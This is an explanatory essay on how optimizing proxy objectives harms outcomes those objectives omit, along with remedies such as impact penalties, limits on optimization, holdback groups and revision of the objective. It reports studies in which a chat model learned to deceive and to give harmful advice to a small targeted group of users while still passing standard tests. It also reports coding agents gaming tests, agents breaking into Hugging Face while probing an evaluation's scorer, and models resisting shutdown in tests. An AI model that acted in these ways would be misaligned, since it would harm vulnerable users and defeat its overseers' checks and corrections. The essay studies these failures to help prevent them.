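A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

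| Conversation | What earned good ratings | Omitted outcome | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting the user's wishes | The user's safety | To encourage drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning a failed booking | Whether the user had a ticket | To claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Later harm | To leave out the risks |
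| Politics | Agreement | An honest answer | To agree with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost all of the conversations, except that it tended to agree with users about politics and behaved badly in some conversations about risky actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Because the researchers compared the same model before and after, the training explains this behavior much better than a lack of ability does. They found similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

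The model could also harm a few users while treating the rest well. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice mainly to them.

This makes the harm hard to find. Suppose the model gives harmful advice to everyone in the 2% and to nobody else. A tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations then has about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the harm, since the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original.

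The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

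Part of the harm arose because the objective counted users' ratings but not their safety, so the model could gain by encouraging drug use. In the booking conversations, however, the ratings were also mistaken, because users approved without being able to see that the booking had failed. Showing them the error would have made the ratings more accurate without adding another outcome to the objective.

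Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They also chose situations in which good ratings and users' interests conflict, and describe the conversations about risky actions as unrealistic. Their results are therefore good evidence of what training can do when such conflicts exist, but not of how often these conflicts occur. A language model judged most of the harmful behavior, so the researchers measured harm through another proxy.

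### Code that passes its tests

Developers often judge coding agents by automated tests, which they can run thousands of times with little effort. The tests check whether a program behaves correctly in particular cases. They usually don't check the documentation or whether the next programmer can understand the code. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can judge both, but each review takes time.

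METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with manual review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge into the project.

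| Problem | Among 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

METR estimated that the four passing attempts would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent could still have saved them time.

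Apart from the main function, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. This suggests that the test results revealed little about the omitted outcomes, though four attempts is a very small sample. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *METR Research Update* added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. METR did not put any human-written code through the same review, so some of the failures may reflect strict reviewers.

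The agent's instructions did cover one of the outcomes, since they included running any checks the project used for formatting and common errors. Three of the four passing attempts still had problems of this kind, so asking for an outcome in a prompt evidently isn't enough to secure it. METR suspects that training on automatically checkable rewards makes agents better at what tests can check than at other parts of the job, but this study didn't examine training.

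METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) adds the missing comparison with human code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems, and a pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which.

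The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, even though every one had already been merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. If so, the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI-written changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human-written ones.

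The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a flaw the earlier study had found in every passing attempt. The maintainers might also have recognized some of the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects.

Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem. Poor quality fits omission well, since the tests don't score it. Failure to fix the problem doesn't fit, because the tests were supposed to measure that. Damage to other code may or may not fit, depending on whether a project's tests were meant to detect it.

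METR found no clear evidence that improvements in test scores reduced code quality. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, which suggests that training affects quality. Scores under human review improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was only weakly significant and much smaller among leading models. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better.

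Human review can also leave an outcome unchecked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Agents altered tests in more than a third of these changes, but only one change in nine included a performance test. In most cases, the tests that maintainers merged also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the software had become faster.

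The researchers found no association between including a test and getting a change accepted. Reviewer inattention probably doesn't fully explain this, because in the five projects studied, someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of agents' proposals and 95% of humans' proposals. Speed is relatively easy to measure, and the researchers recommend giving maintainers a measurement they can repeat.

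Tests also don't show whether a code change includes unnecessary edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) looks for such edits by undoing parts of a change and rerunning the agent's own tests. This method was unavailable for more than half of the changes that solved their problem (3,777 of 6,724), because the researchers could not extract a separate test command from the agent's work to rerun.

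In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident is weak evidence that leaving harm to outsiders out of an objective is enough to cause such harm, because it also involved an attempt to game the score and a failure to isolate the agents, and nobody has shown what the same agents would have done if their objective had counted that harm.

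### Comparing the designs

To show that optimization harmed an omitted outcome, a study needs a good measure of that outcome and a comparison with less optimization.

| Evidence | How researchers or developers observed the outcome | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Diagnoses and laboratory results | Different targets, same patients |
| Milli and colleagues | Users' own ratings | Ranked tweets and latest tweets |
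| Gao and colleagues | Score from a larger reward model | More and less optimization |
| OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | Testers' impressions and public reaction | Before and after several changes |
| Williams and colleagues | Mostly another model's judgment | Same model before and after training |
| METR, 2025 | Manual review | Code that passed and code that failed |
| METR, 2026 | Maintainers' review | AI-written and human-written code |

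The hospital study has the most direct measurements, since blood tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the algorithm. But it compares targets rather than amounts of optimization, and the algorithm had no influence on how sick patients were when it ranked them. METR's reviews also come close to measuring what maintainers care about. They show that the tests miss a great deal, but code can have inadequate documentation even if training didn't make it worse.

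The studies by Gao and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence that optimization causes harm, because they observed the same system as training or selection continued. However, both relied on simulated judgments, and only Williams and colleagues studied outcomes that the objective left out. The experiments with simulated traffic have a similar strength and weakness, because the researchers could vary the agent's capability but had to define true value themselves.

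Milli and colleagues come closest to meeting both requirements with real people. Their users rated the tweets directly, and the study compared tweets ranked by engagement with the latest tweets. But it measured reactions to individual tweets, not how months of using a ranked feed affected people or communities.

Research outside AI has met both requirements more fully. The factory experiments and the arrhythmia trial used random assignment and measured the omitted outcome directly. A platform could similarly assign users at random to feeds optimized for engagement to different degrees, then survey them regularly for a year.

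## Ways to protect omitted outcomes

A designer who can't score an outcome may still be able to protect it. Each method depends on something the designer knows or can control.

| Remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Limit how much the agent changes | Harm to an omitted outcome shows up as a kind of change the agent can detect |
| Limit how hard the agent optimizes | The benefits come before the harm, and the designer knows roughly where to stop |
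| Add more measures | At least one of them registers the harm |
| Revise the objective | Someone notices the harm in time and can still change the objective |

Neth also considers making the agent's preferences coherent, a remedy that needs no such knowledge. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. One such axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. But the axioms don't restrict what the function values. A recommender that maximizes revenue and engagement quality can satisfy all of them while removing all diversity from the feed.

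### Holding omitted outcomes still

In the simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze, the agent pursues its score without changing any omitted outcome. The designer defines the score as the true value calculated with the omitted outcomes at their starting levels. According to Proposition 2, the score then equals true value in every state the agent can reach, so raising the score raises true value by the same amount.

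In the recommender example, R + Q differs from true value only by the fixed sum of diversity and well-being, so optimizing it works as well as optimizing true value. The table shows how the restriction affects the two platforms.

| Starting state | True value at the start | Final value if omitted outcomes can fall | Final value if they stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 14.14 | 19.48 |
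| (2, 2, 4, 4) | 12 | 14.14 | 19.66 |

Both platforms end close to the best possible value of 20. They fall short because the restriction blocks good trades as well as bad ones, such as giving up a little diversity on the first platform for a lot of revenue. It also keeps outcomes at bad levels, so a hostile community would stay hostile.

The score still has to weight the scored outcomes relative to each other as the principal would. Suppose the first platform has reached (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) and its designer changes the score to R + 0.1Q. The agent moves to (5.27, 0.53, 6, 6), and true value falls from 19.48 to 17.79 even though diversity and well-being haven't changed.

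A larger problem is keeping the agent from disturbing outcomes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that there are presumably many of these and that limiting an agent's effect on them will probably remain hard. A path-specific objective doesn't solve this, because it only removes the agent's motive to influence a variable the designer has already identified. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact that don't depend on a list.

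### Penalizing lost options

Limiting all change would stop the agent from doing its job, since a robot can't move a box without changing the room. An alternative is to penalize changes that are hard to reverse. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how easily an agent in state x can reach state y as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ].

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the agent's policies. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. As γ approaches 1, reachability approaches the agent's highest possible probability of ever getting to y.

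The *relative reachability* penalty compares the agent's present state x with a baseline state x′, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It averages the lost reachability over all states y:

penalty = average of max(0, R(x′; y) − R(x; y)).

Suppose a coding agent can put a moved file back in 1 step and restore a deleted file from a backup in 10, but cannot restore a deleted file that has no backup. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the original state is 0.9 after the move, 0.35 after the deletion with a backup, and 0 after the deletion without one. If the baseline is the original state, that state adds 0.1, 0.65 and 1 to the sum in these three cases. With γ = 1, only the permanent deletion would add anything.

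A penalty for lost reachability is useful for protecting files and vases but less useful for protecting a feed. A recommender that shows the same kind of video for a year can return to a varied feed in one step, so it has lost little reachability even though its users have had a dull year. The penalty would apply if a community's members left for good, provided that the agent's model of the world included the members and predicted that they wouldn't return.

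*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures impact by what the agent could still achieve. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals and a baseline action, usually doing nothing. For an action a in state s, the agent receives

reward(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, baseline)| / ΣQᵢ(s, baseline).

Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When all the auxiliary rewards are positive, one common choice is to divide by the baseline total, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

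Suppose an agent has to free disk space and there are two auxiliary goals, reading last month's logs and running the software's tests.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable on logs | Attainable on tests | Relative change | Total if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress the logs | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| Delete the logs | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 | 6 |

The agent compresses the logs for any λ between about 5.7 and 160. With a smaller λ it deletes them, and with a larger one it does nothing. The range is this wide only because one of the auxiliary goals happened to involve the logs.

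Designers may not need to choose the goals so carefully. The paper's abstract, reprinted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method led to cautious but effective behavior even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. In tests on several small grid worlds, versions of the method compared favorably with a method that preserves reachability. A plausible explanation is that breaking something or blocking a path in a small world affects many goals at once, so even a random set of goals would likely include some that are affected.

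This might not carry over to a social platform, because the penalty measures changes in the agent's abilities, not in the welfare of the people it affects. A recommender that makes a community more hostile may still be able to raise clicks, lower clicks or promote any given topic just as well as before. The method protects well-being only if a loss of well-being changes what the agent can do.

### Compared with what?

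Both penalties require a baseline, and each obvious choice can give the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | Bad incentive |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | To prevent changes that other people make |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work after earning the reward for it |
| What would happen if the agent did nothing at this step | None to repair damage it has already done |

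The first problem explains why a robot with a penalty for change broke a moving toy train in the tests by Shah and colleagues. The second would affect an agent rewarded for publishing a safety warning. The world without the agent contains no warning, so the agent could reduce its penalty by deleting the warning afterward. The third baseline, which gives "stepwise" relative reachability its name, avoids both problems by starting from the present state at each step. But once the agent has deleted a file, the file's absence becomes part of the baseline.

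Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A self-driving car that takes no action on a bend leaves the road, so steering would count as a large impact compared with doing nothing. The designer would have to know enough about driving to choose a more sensible default, such as slowing down and staying in lane.

Impact penalties also do not distinguish well between harm and useful change. Suppose the agent in the disk example could build an index that raises what it can achieve on the log goal from 10 to 18. The relative change would be 0.40, the same as for deleting the logs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that counting increases as well as decreases helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. But the agent then receives the same penalty for a helpful improvement as for an equally large loss.

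Tests of language-model agents suggest that the size of a change often isn't what makes it harmful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested agents on 201 office tasks. The agents made unauthorized changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, including failed runs, but in only 8.4% of runs on the others. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alex, and the address book lists two people named Alex. Emailing either one changes the world by about the same amount, so an impact penalty gives the agent little reason to prefer the right Alex.

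The designer may also choose the wrong strength for the penalty, λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ as the agent works instead of fixing it in advance, and allows the designer to replace the Q-values with any other scoring function. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For example, a simple rule with a target of 1% could raise λ by 0.99 after each bad outcome and lower it by 0.01 after each good one, so that λ stays level only when one outcome in a hundred is bad.

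This removes the need to guess λ, but somebody has to recognize bad outcomes when they occur. If the recommender harms community well-being and nobody records it, the rule counts the decision as a success and relaxes the penalty.

### Limiting optimization

A designer who can't say which changes are harmful can instead keep the agent close to behavior that has been acceptable so far. In the version that Marklund and colleagues study, the agent chooses a probability for each policy so as to maximize

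λ × (average proxy score) − (KL divergence from the default probabilities).

Here λ is the optimization pressure, so a larger value weakens the restriction. The best distribution over policies gives each policy its default probability times exp(λ × its proxy score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the default, and as λ grows it increasingly favors the policies with the highest scores.

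Suppose half of the available policies are useless, almost half are useful, and one in a million is disastrous. Useless policies have a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 0, and useful ones have 1 for both. Disastrous policies have a true value of −100 but a proxy score of 5, because the proxy omits the damage they do. By default, the agent picks a policy at random.

| λ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
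|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.91 | −22.94 |
| 5 | 5.00 | −99.90 |

True value is highest when λ is about 1.4, but the proxy score keeps rising past that point, so a designer can't detect the peak from it. Testing may not help much either. At λ = 2, true value is already below the default, but the agent picks a disastrous policy only about once in 190 attempts, so a designer who ran 100 tests would more likely than not see no disaster.

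Marklund and colleagues prove "Goldilocks' Law", which states that some proxy and some level of pressure do better than the default. Their proof uses a proxy that adds independent random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. Under very light pressure, the noise cancels out on average, while the scaled-down copy shifts the agent toward better policies. True value therefore rises at first, at a rate proportional to how much the default policies differ in true value.

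The theorem doesn't establish that every proxy has a safe level of pressure. If one policy in a thousand were disastrous in the example, even the slightest pressure would lower true value. The designer therefore relies on the proxy doing more good than harm near the default, and on choosing λ well. That choice requires some knowledge of how common and how bad the disasters are, both of which depend on the outcomes the proxy omits.

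Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting an agent's capability limits the good it can do. At λ = 1.4, the agent in the example achieves only three quarters of what it would if it always chose a useful policy.

### Knowing when to stop

Designers can also limit optimization by ending it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires an estimate of how different the proxy and the true reward could be, but doesn't require measuring true value during training.

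Skalse and colleagues treat a policy's expected reward as a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which policies improve. The difference between the proxy and the true reward can then be measured by the angle θ between their directions. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The agent starts by moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and move along that limit, so each further change in its behavior raises the proxy less. The rule is to stop when

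(gain in proxy) / (size of the change in policy) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

To see why, suppose the agent's next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. The true reward may be up to θ from the proxy, so it may be up to φ + θ from the step. A step lowers any reward whose direction is more than 90° away, so the step is safe for every possible true reward only if φ + θ is at most 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of change is its length times cos φ, and cos φ is less than sin θ exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90°. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but its Corollary 1 states it correctly.

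The same geometry applies to the recommender, because both its score and true value are plain sums. The score's direction is (1, 1, 0, 0) and true value's direction is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the angle between them is 45°. The table shows where the rule would stop an agent that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and always raises the score as fast as possible.

| Angle the designer assumes | State where the agent stops | True value |
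|---|---|---|
| 10° | (6.96, 6.96, 1.23, 1.23) | 16.38 |
| 30° | (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54) | 19.32 |
| 45° (correct) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 60° | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 19.48 |

The rule won't usually stop an agent exactly at the principal's best state, but it is attractive because the designer never has to measure diversity or well-being. In the example, a designer who forgot well-being, and so counted only three outcomes, would calculate an angle of about 35° and still end with a true value of 19.71.

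Early stopping relies on θ, the designer's estimate of the angle between the proxy and true rewards, being large enough. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the real angle is larger than θ, the result may be as bad as with no early stopping. They suggest estimating θ from the method and data used to learn the reward, or from expensive evaluations such as expert judgments. But if the experts never look at well-being, their judgments will make the proxy seem more accurate than it is.

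The early-stopping rule was tested in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of cases, optimizing the proxy harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the other cases there was no such fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward.

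The experiments used the actual angle between the proxy and true rewards, which a designer wouldn't know. Their proxies were blends of two rewards, so the results don't show how well the stopping rule works when an objective omits particular outcomes. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential, since ordinary optimization can produce more true reward. It might suit a medical system better than a video recommender.

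### Adding measures

Limiting optimization leaves the objective incomplete. A designer can instead score more outcomes, or use several measures of the same outcome so that no single error dominates. For language models, developers can separately train a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, and score each answer by the group's average score, its lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

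Suppose three reward models give a flattering answer scores of 9, 9 and 3, and all three give an honest answer a 6. The flattering answer has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the honest one has the higher minimum. If the third model's low score for flattery is correct, ranking by the minimum selects the better answer even though the other two models favor the flattering one.

This works only if the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same thumbs-up ratings and users enjoy flattery, all three may give the flattering answer a 9. Their agreement would then reflect their shared training data more than the quality of the answer. Neth accepts that doing well on a whole set of proxies can help, but points out that the set may still miss outcomes nobody can measure.

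Another approach is a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that a person or a language model uses to grade each answer. A rubric for a coding agent might include documentation, formatting and readability as well as passing the tests. In METR's manual reviews, code that passed its tests often fell short on these qualities, so a rubric could score several outcomes that the tests omit.

Writing a criterion down doesn't guarantee that the grade reflects the intended quality. An agent can satisfy "includes documentation" with a paragraph that only repeats the function's name, and a language-model judge may accept it. Each criterion is therefore still a correlated proxy for one outcome, but a narrow criterion is easier to inspect and correct than a single overall grade.

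The designer also has to decide how to combine the criteria. Suppose a rubric adds up scores out of 10 for correctness, readability and security. A program with scores of 10, 10 and 2 beats one with 7 for each, by 22 to 21, although the first might be unsafe. Requiring at least 5 on security would rule out the first program.

Any outcome missing from the rubric remains unprotected, as well-being does in the recommender example when the designer scores the other three outcomes. A longer list may also make the designer less inclined to look for missing outcomes.

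### Long-term holdback groups

Some outcomes are too slow or costly to measure for use in a score, but they can still be used to check it. A platform can keep a small random group of users on its old ranking system for a year or more after giving everyone else a new one. Comparing this *holdback group* with the other users shows whether changes that raised clicks in short tests also improved satisfaction, or whether people gradually stopped using the platform.

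The holdback group can be fairly small. Suppose the platform surveys users about their satisfaction and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If it has far more responses from the main group, it needs about 3,100 from the holdback group. Detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 78,000, so a small but widespread loss could easily go undetected.

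A holdback group can also miss harm that spreads between users. Suppose the new ranking makes the whole community more hostile. People in the holdback group read the same comments as everyone else, so both groups become equally unhappy and the comparison shows no difference. Video creators may change what they make to suit the new ranking, which alters the holdback group's feed too. Assigning whole communities or regions to the old or new ranking would reduce this problem, but there are fewer communities than users, so the comparison would be less precise.

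People who leave the platform can distort the results too. If the new ranking drives away its least satisfied users, the average satisfaction of those who remain may rise. The platform should therefore follow everyone it originally assigned and try to survey the people who left.

The agent has no direct incentive to game a holdback, because it is a check rather than an objective. But if the company chose every new ranking system by its holdback results, those results would gradually become a proxy too. They would be a better proxy than clicks because they cover a longer period, but any outcome missing from the survey would remain unprotected.

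### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version of the resource model in which the principal reviews the agent at regular intervals. At each review, the principal sees how the outcomes have changed so far and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off.

Reviews alone do not guarantee the principal a gain. According to Proposition 3, the best the principal can guarantee in the worst case is a gain of zero, by switching the agent off immediately. An agent could raise revenue slightly while destroying a huge amount of diversity, and its score would still rise. If it can do this arbitrarily fast, the principal may suffer a large loss before the first review.

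Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out this behavior by assuming an *efficient* agent, which never moves to a state if it could score at least as well by changing at least one outcome less and none more. The agent may still reduce diversity to make room for revenue, but it won't do so needlessly.

With an efficient agent, the principal can choose an objective that is safe for a while. Under Theorem 3, the principal should score the outcomes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where one more unit of resource would add the most true value. Near the starting state, any increase in the score also raises true value, because the agent takes resources only from outcomes where they add less. On the first platform, the sensitivities of revenue and engagement quality are three times those of diversity and well-being, so the principal should start with R + Q as the score.

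This holds only while the order of the sensitivities stays the same, so the agent must not move too far between reviews. Proposition 4 requires its maximum speed multiplied by the time between reviews to be less than the safe distance. In the recommender example, the objective R + Q is safe as long as revenue and engagement quality are both lower than diversity and well-being. If the agent can move at most 0.1 units a day, the number of days between reviews must be less than ten times the safe distance.

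| State at the review | Safe distance | Latest time for the next review |
|---|---|---|
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 1.60 | 16 days |
| (4.5, 4.5, 5.45, 5.45) | 0.67 | 6.7 days |
| (4.9, 4.9, 5.10, 5.10) | 0.14 | 1.4 days |

The principal has to review the agent more often, or slow it down, as the platform approaches its best state. A review schedule that is safe at first can therefore become unsafe later, even if the agent gets no faster.

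Revising the objective also works better when the agent can hold the other outcomes fixed. At each step, the principal scores only the outcomes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the agent leaves the rest unchanged. This process converges to the principal's best state, assuming compactness and standard mathematical forms of diminishing returns and rising costs (Proposition 5). In the recommender example, four revisions are enough.

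| Outcomes scored | State afterward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

### What revision requires

The second and fourth revisions score well-being, which the designer originally left out because nobody had a good measure of it. Neth raises this problem as an objection to the whole procedure. The principal must be able to measure any outcome that might need scoring, and must know all the sensitivities, which depend on true value. The agent must also hold the remaining outcomes fixed, which is difficult if nobody can measure them. A principal who could do all this might not need a proxy.

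The objection is strong against Proposition 5 but somewhat weaker against Theorem 3. A platform that can't survey its users after every recommendation might still survey them about well-being every few months and use the results to decide what to score next. This would fail only when well-being became one of the most sensitive outcomes, because the principal would then have to score it or switch the agent off.

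A principal who can't score well-being might also do almost as well by protecting it. If the agent on the first platform could hold well-being at 6 while the designer scored the other three outcomes, the outcomes would end at (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), with a true value of 19.86. Making sure that well-being stays at 6 is still difficult.

Neth also objects that Proposition 5 depends on compactness, which rules out any true value with a minimum. This matters less here than for Theorem 2. If we compress true value into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states, all the sensitivities in a given state change by the same factor. The principal would therefore score the same outcomes at each step, and the agent on the recommender platform would still reach (5, 5, 5, 5).

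Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the principal about outcomes it is uncertain about, as an agent using inverse reward design might ask about lava. The principal then wouldn't have to find out everything by observation. Asking helps only if the agent represents the relevant outcome and recognizes its own uncertainty. For example, a recommender that doesn't represent harassment of non-users won't ask about it.

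### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". The principal builds the best proxy available, lets the agent optimize it, and stops the agent when true value starts to fall. The principal then looks for a better proxy and repeats the process. The principal needs only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not a measure of each outcome.

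The rule may not lead to the best state, or even to an improvement, since true value falls immediately if the platform starts at its best state. But it avoids the long decline that a fixed objective would cause, provided the principal notices the change.

Delay makes this much harder. Suppose the agent starts from (5, 5, 5, 5) and lowers diversity and well-being by 0.05 a day each, using all the freed attention for revenue and engagement quality. A principal who finds out after 20 days stops the agent at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4) and has lost 0.34 units of true value. One who finds out after 80 days stops it at (7, 7, 1, 1) and has lost 4 units, almost twelve times as much after a delay only four times as long.

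The principal must also work out whether the agent caused the fall. Neth notes that the agent might even be helping while something else makes things worse, in which case stopping it would do further harm. A holdback group can help, because an election or a natural disaster affects both groups while the new ranking directly affects only one, but it can't help when the agent's harm spreads equally to both.

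A principal who knows that the agent is causing harm must still be able to stop the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that an agent must not hinder the principal's efforts to adjust its objective. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown in tests, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He considers this problem easier to solve than building an optimal proxy for every state. People can also obstruct changes. A public body may have legal or institutional reasons to keep a failing target, and a company whose revenue is still rising may be reluctant to act on a survey showing that its users are worse off.
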